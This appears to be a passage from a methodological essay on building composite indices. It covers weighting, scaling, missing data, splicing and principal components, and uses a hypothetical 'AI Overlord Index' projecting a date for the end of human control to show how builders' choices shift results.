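An index that includes every available indicator can overweight whatever several of them measure. Suppose an index gives a third of the weight each to the share of firms that use AI, the share of workers who use it, and the estimated loss if it were withdrawn. AI use then makes up two thirds of the index. In general, if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing's total weight is w₁ + w₂.

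A high correlation between two indicators can be a sign that one is redundant, but it doesn't prove it. The OECD handbook gives an example from business readiness, where the percentage of firms that use the internet and the percentage with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The builder of the index still has to decide whether the two indicators cover different aspects of the subject. Two poor surveys of business use of AI might hardly correlate at all, but including both would still count the same thing twice.

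The handbook also warns against mixing inputs, such as research spending, with outputs, such as new products. The AI Overlord Index includes Big Tech's spending on buildings and machines and the code changes that AI agents make. The index may therefore count some of the same growth twice, once when companies pay for it and again when it produces results.

### Missing data

The damage from missing data depends on why the data are missing. If a server failure wipes out a random tenth of survey answers, estimates from the rest are less precise but not biased. If small firms reply less often, the builder can correct for size, provided that within each size group, firms that use AI are as likely to reply as firms that don't. The hardest case is when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, and the handbook notes that no statistical test can detect this.

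AI research may be such a case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. Companies with the most advanced automation presumably have the most to hide, so an average of published figures could be too low.

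Leaving a missing indicator out of an average implicitly gives it a value. Suppose a dimension has two equally weighted indicators, one of which scores 60 while the other is missing. Averaging only the available score gives 60, which assumes the missing score is also 60. Entering zero for the missing score gives 30, and using last year's score of 20 gives 40. Multiple imputation fills the gap with several plausible values and calculates the index for each, so the spread of results shows some of the uncertainty.

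Sometimes the builder knows only a lower bound for an indicator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. If the builder recorded this as 16 and the next model managed 60 hours, the indicator might not rise, because the existing tasks couldn't measure the increase.

### Two scaling formulas

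The next step is to put percentages, dollars and hours on one scale. Min-max scaling uses a lower and an upper limit:

score = 100 × (value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Standardisation uses the average of the series and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around that average:

score = (value − average) / standard deviation

The builder can set the min-max limits at the lowest and highest values observed so far, or fix them in advance. This choice is crucial for an index that people follow over time. Suppose that 10%, 15% and 20% of firms use AI in three successive years, and 35% in the fourth.

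| Method | Year 3 score, calculated in year 3 | Year 3 score, recalculated in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max, limits from the data | 100 | 40 |
| Min-max, limits fixed at 0% and 100% | 20 | 20 |
| Standardisation | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Two of the methods change the third year's score even though nothing about that year has changed. Fixed limits avoid this problem and produce scores that are easy to explain, but someone has to choose the limits.

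Standardisation doesn't require that choice and gives every indicator the same spread, which makes it useful for comparing many countries in a single year. But it hides how large the changes are. A rise from 1% to 1.5% to 2% would get the same scores as the rise from 10% to 15% to 20%. Extreme values strongly influence standardised scores, and they can also distort min-max scores when the limits come from the data.

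### Limits as hidden weights

In a weighted average of min-max scores, raising an indicator by one unit adds

100 × weight / (upper limit − lower limit)

to the index. A narrower range therefore has the same effect as a larger weight. Suppose two equally weighted indicators are the share of firms that use AI and the share of hospital decisions that AI makes. With limits of 0% and 100% for both, a one-point rise in either adds 0.5 to the index. If the builder lowers the upper limit for hospitals to 40%, a one-point rise there adds 1.25.

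This can reverse a ranking:

| | Firms | Hospital decisions | Index, both limits at 100% | Index, hospital limit at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 20% | 40 | 55 |
| Country B | 40% | 30% | 35 | 57.5 |

Changing the limits used to rescale an indicator can change its influence on the index, even when the data and the nominal weights (the ones written in the formula) stay the same. *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, 2024) tested this effect on the Environmental Performance Index and the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index. Changing only the limits altered the rankings remarkably. The paper also lists 15 other indices that use such limits and could have the same problem. A builder who justifies only the weights therefore leaves part of each indicator's influence unjustified.

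### How far away is 100?

The upper limit matters even more in the AI Overlord Index because the Bureau of AI uses it to project a date. Assume that every dimension uses linear scaling, so that equal steps in the data add equal numbers of points, and that the brakes gauge stays as it is. If the builder puts 100 twice as far from the level of November 2022, every score halves. The index falls from 40.5 to about 20.3 and its yearly rise from 11.5 to 5.75. The remaining distance then takes

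(100 − 20.25) / 5.75 = 13.9 years,

which moves the projected end of human control from 2031 to 2040.

| Distance from zero to 100 | Index | Yearly rise | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the present distance | 50.6 | 14.4 | March 2030 |
| Present distance | 40.5 | 11.5 | December 2031 |
| 1.5 times | 27.0 | 7.7 | April 2036 |
| 2 times | 20.3 | 5.75 | August 2040 |

The state of the world is the same in every row. To defend the 2031 date, the builder would need evidence that AI would effectively be in charge at the present anchors, rather than only at values 50% higher.

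Such evidence is hard to imagine for some indicators. A count of code changes has no natural maximum. The share of firms using AI can't exceed 100%, but every firm could use AI, as every firm uses electricity, without losing control of anything. The dimension for what AI can do cites model scores from Epoch AI, a research group that describes the absolute values of its capabilities index as meaningless by themselves, though comparisons between models are meaningful. No value on that index marks the point at which AI takes charge.

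The anchors for loss on withdrawal are more natural. If the builder expresses the loss as a percentage of value added, 0 means society would lose nothing without AI, and 100 means the loss would equal all value added in that period.

The builder must also choose between a linear scale and a logarithmic one, on which each doubling of an indicator adds the same number of points. Suppose the builder assigns 0 to an indicator's starting value and 100 to a thousandfold increase. An indicator that has grown tenfold then scores 0.9 on the linear scale and 33.3 on the logarithmic one. Doubling the upper anchor would halve the linear score but lower the logarithmic score only to 30.3. Logarithms suit series that grow by a steady percentage, such as computing power, but can't be used for a series that starts at zero.

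### When a new source joins

The AI Overlord Index rose from 11.5 to 15.0 in January 2025, when the OpenRouter data was added, compared with an average rise of about 0.6 a month over the previous 11 months. Some of the January rise may be real, since the index also rose by 2.6 in December, but adding a source can easily cause a jump by itself. Suppose a dimension with a weight of 32% contains one measure, which scores 20. If a second measure that scores 50 is added with equal weight, the dimension's score rises to 35 and the index gains 4.8 points, even though nothing in the world has changed.

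A source that starts late also has no value for November 2022, the date the Bureau of AI uses as its zero point. The current Census question, for example, dates only from November 2025. The score then depends on an assumed starting value. If a quarter of businesses now use AI and 100 means all of them do, the score is 25 assuming none did in November 2022, or 21 assuming 5% did.

Splicing joins an old series to a new one without treating the difference between them as a real change. Ideally, the two series overlap for a while. If the old question gives 10% during the overlap and the new one gives 17%, the builder multiplies all earlier figures by 1.7, so the 7% of early 2025 becomes 11.9%. Adding seven points instead would give 14%. Multiplication is usually safer for low figures, because adding seven points would imply that 7% of firms used AI even when the old figure was zero.

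The Census Bureau replaced its question outright, so a splice has to assume that actual use stayed the same between the last old survey and the first new one. Ramp (2026), a financial software company, reported that one Census economist opposed the change because the Bureau would no longer be able to track growth since 2023. A builder who doesn't trust the splice can mark the break instead, as the Federal Reserve (2026) does in a note below its chart.

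Epoch AI uses a more elaborate form of linking for its capabilities index. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Old and new benchmarks can be put on the same scale because some models have been tested on both.

For a whole index, the builder can compare each month with the previous one using only the measures available in both. Suppose the measures that existed in December 2024 would have raised the AI Overlord Index from 11.5 to 12.1 in January. The builder would publish 12.1 instead of 15.0 and subtract the 2.9-point difference from every later value, so the value for October 2026 would be 37.6. This removes the false jump, but even with every measure at its upper anchor, the index would then fall at least 2.9 points short of 100.

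The builder can instead estimate the new measure for each month back to November 2022 and recalculate the index. October 2026 would stay at 40.5, but the earlier values would change and the jump would spread over 26 months. This method is better for an index whose level has a stated meaning, provided that the builder marks the estimated months and shows how uncertain the estimates are.

An indicator added late can still affect the projected date if it joins during the 12 months used to calculate the rate of increase. The current Census question joined in November 2025, when the AI Overlord Index rose by 0.4 points. If the new question caused that entire rise, the real increase over the year was 11.1 points instead of 11.5, and the projected date moves from December 2031 to February 2032. The distortion would disappear in the following month's issue, when November 2025 becomes the starting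 point of the 12-month period.

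## Weights chosen by people

Weights set the exchange rates between an index's dimensions. The Bureau of AI gives 32% to what AI does on its own and 12% to money and compute, so one point of AI autonomy is worth 32/12, or about 2.7, points of money and compute. People who choose weights tend to think about how important each dimension is rather than about these exchange rates.

People need to know how much of each thing is at stake before they can turn a judgment about which matters more into a weight. Most people would say that health matters more than money, for example, but few would pay $10,000 to avoid a cold. In an index, the amounts at stake depend on the anchors. If the builder doubles the distance between the anchors for spending, the weight on spending has to double relative to the others to keep the same rate of exchange. Experts who vote on weights before the builder has set the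 anchors don't know how much of one indicator they are trading for another.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) note in *Ratings and rankings* that index builders present weights as judgements of importance and readers take them that way. The paper quotes a 2009 report by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others, which found that builders are often very open about how they set weights but rarely justify the value judgements involved.

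### Equal weights

Giving every dimension the same weight is still a judgement, because it sets every rate of exchange at one to one. The result also depends on how the builder divided the subject into dimensions. The table applies equal weights to the AI Overlord Index's scores for October 2026. Under the published weights, those scores give 45.9 before brakes.

| Dimensions, equally weighted | Index before brakes |
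|---|---|
| The five published dimensions | 42.4 |
| Four, after merging what AI does on its own with what AI can do | 38.4 |
| Six, after splitting what AI does on its own into coding and other work | 46.2 |

The merged dimension's score is the average of its two parts' scores, and both halves of the split dimension keep the original score of 65.3. The three rows therefore use the same information, but their scores differ by up to 7.8 points.

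The Blavatnik Index of Public Administration, which compares countries' public administrations, takes simple averages at every level, but a single metric can still count for 0.179% to 6.25% of the total, a 35-fold difference. Metrics that are alone in their theme count the most, and those that share a theme with many others count far less. For example, the only metric for border services makes up one of four themes in one of four domains, so its weight is 25% of 25%, or 6.25%. When a country has no data for a metric, its other metrics count for more, so two countries' scores may be based on different weights.

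An index can also weight its categories equally but the components within them unequally. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis uses to compare AI models, gives four categories 25% each. Individual tests count for 5% to 15% of the total score. In the coding category, one test makes up 60% and another 40%.

Equal weights are easiest to defend when the division into components comes from a theory or a law, not the builder's convenience, and nobody has a good reason to prefer other weights. If the components share a unit, equal weights are hard to defend. In the earlier example of freight and advertising, they would have put the loss on withdrawal at 19.2% of value added, when the true figure was 15.6%.

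### Dividing 100 points among experts

In budget allocation, the index's builder gives each expert 100 points to divide among the dimensions and averages the answers. The average can hide disagreement. If half the panel gives a dimension 60 points and the other half gives it 20, its weight is 40%, which no expert proposed. The weights also depend on who is on the panel, since employees of AI companies and trade unionists might well divide the points differently.

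*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this method shaped the weights of a current index. The index scores 135 countries on five equally weighted dimensions, such as labour and skills, or trust and safety. Within each dimension, 60% of the score comes from government policy on AI, 30% from enabling conditions, such as the rule of law and the affordability of devices, and 10% from the work of civil society organisations, so one point for policy counts as much as six for civil society.

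For the first edition, the index's own core team set the weights by dividing 100 points among the groups of indicators. It gave 80 to government frameworks and actions and 20 to non-state actors, which then included companies and universities. For the 2026 edition, the team adapted these weights to a new structure through internal discussion. It kept the assumption, which a panel of campaigners might have disputed, that government policy is the main driver of responsible AI and civil society plays a supporting role.

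Adeleke and colleagues say they gave civil society a weight of 10% partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because its data are less available and less comparable between countries. They expect to raise the weight when better data arrive. The relative weight of government policy and civil society could therefore change even if nobody's view of their importance did. Reducing the weight of unreliable data may be sensible, but a builder who does so should also publish the weight each dimension would have if all the data were equally good, so that readers can separate judgements about importance from adjustments for data quality.

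The 100 points covered only the broad groups of indicators. Below that level, the index takes simple averages, which produce weights that may surprise readers:

| Indicator | Calculation | Weight before the misuse penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on reskilling and upskilling | 20% × 60% / 3 | 4% |
| Policy on human oversight of AI | 20% × 60% / 4 | 3% |
| Share of electricity from low-carbon sources | 20% × 30% / 2 | 3% |
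| Civil society work on ethics and sustainability | 20% × 10% | 2% |

The low-carbon share, which includes hydropower and nuclear power, has the same weight as a country's policy on human oversight of AI, and it may affect the country's rank more. A statistical audit removed one indicator at a time, and removing the low-carbon share shifted countries by a combined 34 places, more than removing any other indicator. The audit also suggested that one ethics indicator was somewhat redundant and could have had a lower weight, but the team kept equal weights because they were simpler and easier to communicate.

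The scoring of the evidence also sets how much one kind of evidence counts relative to another. A government guideline on AI starts at 7 points, a draft framework starts at 1, and each government initiative adds 2, up to a limit of 6. A guideline is therefore worth three and a half initiatives before anyone considers what either contains.

The index penalizes government misuse of AI separately. Researchers look for documented cases in seven categories, including social scoring, biometric surveillance and disinformation. One case reduces a country's final score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%. The penalty affects 35 of the 135 countries.

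Adeleke and colleagues apply the penalty at the end so that good performance elsewhere can't fully offset misuse. A country with one documented case can't score above 96, but below that ceiling it can make up the loss. For example, a country with one documented case that scores 70 before the penalty has a final score of 67.2, and a rise of 4.9 points in its policy scores would bring it back to 70. The penalty therefore sets a rate at which gains elsewhere offset misuse, although that rate doesn't appear among the weights.

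The same misuse also lowers a well-governed country's score more. One case lowers a score of 80 by 3.2 points but a score of 30 by only 1.2. And because the evidence has to be public, governments that restrict information are more likely to escape the penalty.

Expert allocation is easiest to defend when the rate of exchange depends on facts the experts know. Hospital managers and grid engineers can estimate better than a random sample of the public what their sectors would lose without AI. They are no better at judging how much prosperity people should give up to keep the final say over interest rates.

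### Comparing two things at a time

Dividing 100 points carefully among many items is hard. The analytic hierarchy process, developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, calculates the weights from people's comparisons of two items at a time.

Suppose an expert on responsible AI thinks policy is twice as important as enabling conditions, and enabling conditions are three times as important as civil society. To be consistent, the expert must rate policy six times as important as civil society. The weights are then in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%, the same weights the Global Index on Responsible AI uses.

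Real answers seldom fit together so well. If the expert says four instead of six, the builder can put the answers in a grid and take the geometric mean of each row, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Dividing each mean by the sum of the means gives the weights. (Saaty's original method uses matrix algebra, but gives the same weights for three items.)

| | Compared with policy | Compared with enabling conditions | Compared with civil society | Geometric mean | Weight |
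|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Enabling conditions | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Civil society | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The calculation produces weights even when an expert's answers contradict each other. If the expert in the table kept the other two answers but rated civil society twice as important as policy, the three answers would be circular, yet the method would return weights of 33%, 38% and 29%. Builders therefore calculate a consistency ratio, which compares the contradictions in the expert's answers with those in random answers. The usual limit is 0.1. The answers in the table score about 0.02 and the circular ones about 0.6.

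Even when an expert's answers are consistent, the weights can be arbitrary because they depend on the scale that turns words into numbers. On Saaty's scale, "moderately more important" means three times as important, so with two items the weights are 75% and 25%. If the builder had defined it as twice as important, the same answer would have given 67% and 33%.

The number of questions also grows quickly, because n items require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The AI Overlord Index would need 10 comparisons for its five dimensions and 66 for its twelve measures. The method suits a handful of items, and it works better when the builder asks about specific changes, such as a rise from 0 to 100 on each scale, instead of importance in general.

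### Asking the public what it would trade

A survey of trade-offs can supply weights by asking people to choose between whole situations. Opinion polls often ask how worried people are about various problems, but those answers don't supply weights, because a person may worry more about job losses than about unaccountable officials simply because job losses seem more likely.

For example, respondents might choose which of two imaginary countries they would rather live in. In Country A, losing AI for 30 days would cost 10% of value added, and officials can overrule every automated decision about welfare benefits. In Country B, the loss would be 5%, but nobody can overrule 2% of the decisions. Researchers vary the figures until respondents split evenly between the countries. If they split evenly at these figures, two percentage points of decisions that nobody can overrule are as bad as five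 points of lost value added, so each point of such decisions counts as much as 2.5 points of loss.

The builder then converts this rate into weights. If both scales run from 0% to 100%, the weights are 71% for irreversible decisions and 29% for economic loss. If the builder sets the upper anchor for irreversible decisions at 40%, each point on that scale represents 0.4 percentage points. One point is then worth 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 point of economic loss, and the weights become 50% each. The public's preferences are the same in both cases. The survey question uses percentages that have a meaning outside the index, so the builder can change the anchors without repeating the survey.

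An even split may mean that most people find the two countries about equally attractive, or that half would never accept irreversible decisions while the other half don't care about them. The builder also has to decide whose answers count, since people who live on benefits have more at stake than others. A trade-off rate that holds for 2% of decisions may not hold for 50%, but a weighted average applies the same rate throughout.

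Such a survey is a better source of weights for lost human control than for dependence. Respondents can draw on their own values to say whether they would give up some prosperity to keep the right of appeal, but they would mostly be guessing at a factual question such as whether hospitals could manage without AI for 30 days.

### Why weight differs from influence

Even a well-chosen weight doesn't show how much a dimension affects the ranking. If every country scores 50 on a dimension with a weight of 40%, that dimension adds 20 points to each country's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. A dimension's influence also depends on how much its scores vary and how they correlate with scores on the other dimensions.

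Paruolo and colleagues measure effective influence with the correlation ratio, introduced by the statistician Karl Pearson:

correlation ratio = variance of the index's average at each value of an indicator / variance of the index

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we group countries that have the same score on one indicator and average the index within each group. If these averages vary almost as much as the index itself, we can closely predict a country's index value from its indicator score, and the ratio is close to 1. If all the groups have the same average, the ratio is 0. In practice few countries have identical scores, so Paruolo and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the data instead. When the curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the index.

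A university dean might rate staff on publications, teaching and administration, and give each a weight of one third because the dean wants all three to matter equally.

| Case | Publications | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications have seven times the variance of the other two, and nothing is correlated | 0.778 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| All variances are equal, and teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 | 0.227 | 0.657 | 0.657 |

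With unequal variances, publications have 49 times as much influence as teaching. Standardising the scores to a variance of 1 removes that difference but not the effect of correlation. The variance of the index is then (3 + 2 × 0.7)/9, or 4.4/9. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two scores, so their covariance with the index is 1/3 and their squared correlation with it is (1/9)/(4.4/9) = 0.227. Teaching has a correlation of 0.7 with administration, so its covariance with the index is 1.7/3 and its squared correlation is (2.89/9)/(4.4/9) = 0.657. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications, although the formula weights them equally.

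The three ratios in that case add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration carry some of the same information, so the ratios aren't shares of a total. A measure from educational testing does produce shares, by dividing the covariance between an indicator's weighted score and the index by the variance of the index. Here the shares are 23% for publications and 39% each for teaching and administration. Paruolo and colleagues prefer the correlation ratio because these shares can be negative and rely on straight-line relationships.

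### Influence in published indices

Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to six published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy and income a weight of 33% each, adult literacy 22%, and enrolment in education 11%. The correlation ratios were nearly equal, at 0.80 for life expectancy, 0.84 for income, 0.78 for literacy and 0.81 for enrolment. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in a case like this, where countries that do well on one component tend to do well on the others, so each component ranks countries in much the same way.

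In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking of universities, the ratio of teachers to students had twice the weight of employers' opinions (20% against 10%) but less than half the influence (0.21 against 0.54). The biggest gap between weight and influence was in the Sustainable Society Index, which gave the sustainable use of resources and a "sustainable world" the same weight, two sevenths. Holding the score for resource use fixed would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance. Doing the same with the score for a sustainable world would have removed less than a tenth, because some dimensions were negatively correlated.

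Changing the weights cannot always correct such gaps. Paruolo and colleagues calculated, for five of the six indices, the weights that would make each component's influence match its stated importance. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, so a country or university would lose points by improving on that component. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights, which raised the weight on the sustainable world from 29% to 41% and cut the weight on resource use from 29% to 16%.

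*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) added tools that show why this happens. One gives a margin of error for each correlation ratio. Another splits the ratio into a part that comes from the indicator's correlations with other indicators and a part that is its own. If nearly all of an indicator's influence comes from those correlations, changing its weight will have little effect. A search program then looks for weights that bring each indicator's influence as close as possible to the builder's target, even when relationships are curved.

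Becker and colleagues tried the tools on the Resource Governance Index, which rates 58 countries on the transparency and accountability of their oil, gas and mining sectors. The index assigned a weight of 40% to reporting practices and 20% to each of three other dimensions, but reporting practices had only 30% of the total influence. Making each dimension's influence match its assigned weight required a weight of 130% for reporting practices and −46% for safeguards and quality controls. When the program could use only positive weights, it put almost all the weight on reporting practices. This raised their influence to only 37%, because the other three dimensions were correlated with them and so kept most of their own influence. Under these weights, South Africa fell 31 places and Algeria rose 18.

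Correcting the weights was much easier for an index of how well landscapes retain water, whose indicators were weakly correlated. Raising groundwater's weight from 20% to 29% and cutting slope's from 20% to 10%, with smaller changes to the other three weights, gave all five indicators equal influence.

Whether a dimension's influence should match its weight depends on what the weights mean. If the builder has told readers that two dimensions matter equally in separating good performers from bad, a large gap between influence and weight makes that statement false. But if the weights are rates of exchange with a sound basis, the gap may be harmless. Suppose that losing AI would cost every country $200 million in freight and between $10 million and $50 million in advertising. Freight has a correlation ratio of 0 because the loss is the same everywhere, yet it accounts for at least 80% of every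 country's total. Raising its weight would make the total wrong. Becker and colleagues advise against adopting the calculated weights blindly and offer them as a learning tool. The builder of a dependence index should publish the correlation ratios so that readers know which dimensions most affect the ranking, but need not change the weights.

### What moved the AI Overlord Index

Correlation ratios would reveal little about the AI Overlord Index, which tracks the whole world over time instead of comparing countries. Any series that has climbed steadily since 2022 would correlate strongly with the index, whatever its weight. It is more useful to multiply each dimension's change by its weight to find how much it contributed to the index's movement. The table does this for the total before brakes. Every dimension started at 0 in November 2022, so its share of the total rise since then equals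 its share of the present total.

| Dimension | Nominal weight | Share of the rise since November 2022 | Share of the rise in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does on its own | 32% | 46% | 68% |
| What AI can do | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| How much we lean on it | 20% | 11% | −2% |
| What AI broke | 14% | 5% | −2% |
| Money and compute | 12% | 14% | 36% |

AI autonomy contributed about 68% of October's 1.1-point rise, and money and compute contributed about 36%, three times its nominal weight. AI capability contributed nothing, despite its weight of 22%. One month can be unusual, but weights and contributions also differ over the longer period. The dimension closest to dependence, how much we lean on AI, has a fifth of the weight but has contributed about a ninth of the rise since 2022.

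With equal weights, the total before brakes in October would have been 42.4 instead of 45.9. The headline figure would have been 37.4 instead of 40.5, if the inferred formula for the brakes is right. The total before brakes would still have risen by 1.1 points that month, but the main reason would have been spending by Big Tech instead of the work of AI agents. Money and compute would have accounted for 62% of the rise and AI autonomy for 44%, with small falls elsewhere offsetting the extra 6%.

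## Weights computed from the data

Weights calculated from the indicators are the same whoever runs the program, but they don't settle arguments about what the weights should be. Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, warn that such weights conflict with the philosopher David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A table of how 100 countries score on economic loss and on irreversible decisions contains only facts, so no calculation on it can show how much prosperity people should give up to keep a right of appeal.

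The objection is weaker for dependence, since the amount society would lose without AI is a fact. But most statistical methods use only the indicators, not the loss, so to get weights they have to assume that the way indicators vary shows how much each one matters.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis replaces many indicators with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. With two indicators, it takes four steps:

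1. Standardise both indicators, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between them. Suppose it is 0.6.
3. Find the coefficients a and b that give the sum az₁ + bz₂ the largest variance, where z₁ and z₂ are the standardised indicators. The squares of a and b must add up to 1, because otherwise larger coefficients would always give a larger variance. The variance of the sum is then 1 + 2ab × 0.6, which is largest when a and b are both 0.71.
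4. Compare that variance, 1.6, with the total variance of the two indicators, which is 2. This weighted sum, the first component, explains 80% of the variation.

The second component is the difference between the two indicators and explains the other 20%. The first component has equal coefficients for any two positively correlated indicators, whatever they measure, so deaths during AI outages and complaints about chatbots would get the same weight.

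With three indicators, the weights depend on which ones move together. Suppose that, across many countries, the losses that hospitals and banks would suffer without AI have a correlation of 0.8, and the loss in freight has a correlation of 0.2 with each. The first component is

0.67 × hospitals + 0.67 × banks + 0.30 × freight

and explains 63% of the variation. The squared coefficients add up to 1, so a builder can use them as weights. Freight gets 9%, because it has little in common with the other two. It would still get 9% if it accounted for 80% of the loss in dollars, since standardising the indicators removes the dollars from the calculation.

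The builder also has choices to make, and they can change the weights several times over:

| Method | Hospitals | Banks | Freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component, coefficients rescaled to add up to 100% | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| First component, squared coefficients | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| First two components, combined | 32% | 32% | 36% |

The last row follows a procedure in the OECD handbook. It adjusts the components so that each indicator belongs mainly to one of them, and then weights each component by the variation it explains. Here freight is almost the only indicator in the second component, which has a variance of 0.91. One rule of thumb in the handbook is to drop any component with a variance below 1, and another sets the limit at 0.7. Freight's weight is therefore 9% under the first rule and 36% under the second.

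According to the handbook, weights from this method correct for overlapping information and don't measure importance. But in the first two rows of the table, hospitals and banks get the most weight because they overlap, so those weights don't correct for overlap either. The method can't produce weights if no indicators are correlated.

The handbook's example is the Technology Achievement Index, which has eight indicators for each country. The university indicator gets a weight of 16% under one method of extracting the components and 2% under another. The first component correlates strongly and positively with internet use, electricity and schooling, but its correlation with technology exports is −0.64. The procedure squares these correlations, which removes the minus sign, so it treats indicators that conflict in the same way as indicators that agree.

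### When every series rises

Series that follow one society over time can be correlated just because they all rise. Suppose three series each rise by a constant amount every month. Any two of them have a correlation of 1, so the first principal component gives them equal weights and explains 100% of the variation, but it shows only how many months have passed. A child's age also rises by a constant amount every month, so if the builder added it to the index, it would get a quarter of the weight. All five dimensions of the AI Overlord Index have risen since November 2022, so their first component would mostly measure the date.

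The same thing can happen without any trend. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a random step, like a running total that goes up by 1 for heads and down by 1 for tails. Onatski and Wang's *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021) shows that a few components account for nearly all of the variation in many such series, even when the series are unrelated. The standard tests then suggest that a few common causes drive the data.

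A follow-up paper, Onatski and Wang's *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024), gives the figures from which the shares follow. For many long random walks, the variances of the components are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These fractions add up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so component number k appears to explain

6 / (π²k²)

of the variation. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third, or 83% for the three together. The true number of common causes is zero.

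Much of a random walk's movement over a given period is one slow rise or fall, because the walk tends to drift away from its starting point. Principal component analysis can line up these drifts by giving negative coefficients to the series that fell. Plotted over time, the first component of unrelated random walks is half a cosine wave, a smooth curve from one extreme to the other. Someone who expected to find people steadily losing control to AI could easily mistake this curve for confirmation.

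Components computed from slowly changing series have misled experienced economists. Onatski and Wang recount how Harald Uhlig, commenting in 2009 on a study of 245 economic series, generated unrelated artificial series that changed as slowly as the real ones. The components explained about as much of the artificial data as of the real data, a match so close that Uhlig at first blamed a coding error.

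Principal components can also mislead in milder cases. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022) simulated 100 unrelated series, half of them random walks and half pure noise. With 100 observations of each, the first three components seemed to explain 38% of the variation, and a standard test always found at least two common causes. When the paper replaced the random walks with series that slowly return to their average, the first component alone still seemed to explain more than a third of the variation, even with 1,000 observations.

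In another of these simulations, half of the series shared a trend, and the test correctly found exactly one common cause every time. A large first component can therefore reflect a real common cause, but it is weak evidence for one.

Several checks can tell the two situations apart:

- Onatski and Wang advise researchers to repeat the analysis on the changes from one period to the next. If the components look very different, the original result may be false. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) argue for using changes even when only a small proportion of the series drift, and only mildly.
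- Hamilton and colleagues forecast each series from its own past and analyse the forecast errors. With forecasts one period ahead, the test correctly found no common cause in every simulation, even with 100 observations.
- *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a paper on the evolution of influenza, calculates the components from the first half of the data and applies them to the second half. For unrelated random walks, the first component's advantage largely disappears.

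An index that starts in November 2022 has 48 monthly values by October 2026, which give 47 monthly changes, fewer than in any of these simulations. Even with more data, weights based on monthly changes would be higher for indicators that jump in the same months, such as when a popular model comes out. These jumps don't measure how society would cope without AI.

### Looking for a hidden cause

Latent-variable models estimate the hidden cause behind a reflective measure from the pattern of its indicators. Item response theory, the method that the Epoch Capabilities Index borrows from educational testing, is a model of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula for AI models and benchmarks:

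expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones.

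No benchmark has a fixed weight in this statistical model. With a slope of 2, an increase of 0.1 in an AI model's capability raises its expected score from 50% to 55% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On a benchmark three units easier, the same increase raises the score only from 99.75% to 99.80%. Easy benchmarks therefore lose influence as AI models improve, without anyone revising the weights. The method also works when many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations.

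The scale is a convention. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so somebody has to fix two points. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts this with METR's time horizon, which measures AI by how long people would need for the tasks it can complete. Because the index isn't tied to an outside quantity, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks, but the result is harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues found, however, that their capability estimates predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

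Benchmark scores plausibly have a common cause, because more computing power, better data and better training methods tend to improve a model's results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge together. Ho and colleagues admit that no single number fully captures what a model can do, and the errors in their predictions show where the assumption fails. Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R² was still 0.71.

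Dependence has no obvious common cause of this kind. Cheaper and better AI may encourage every sector to use it, but the loss if AI were withdrawn also depends on whether hospitals keep enough radiologists, banks keep their old software and freight companies train dispatchers. Each sector can change its fallback without affecting the others. A latent-variable model would treat the resulting differences as error, although they are part of what the index should add up.

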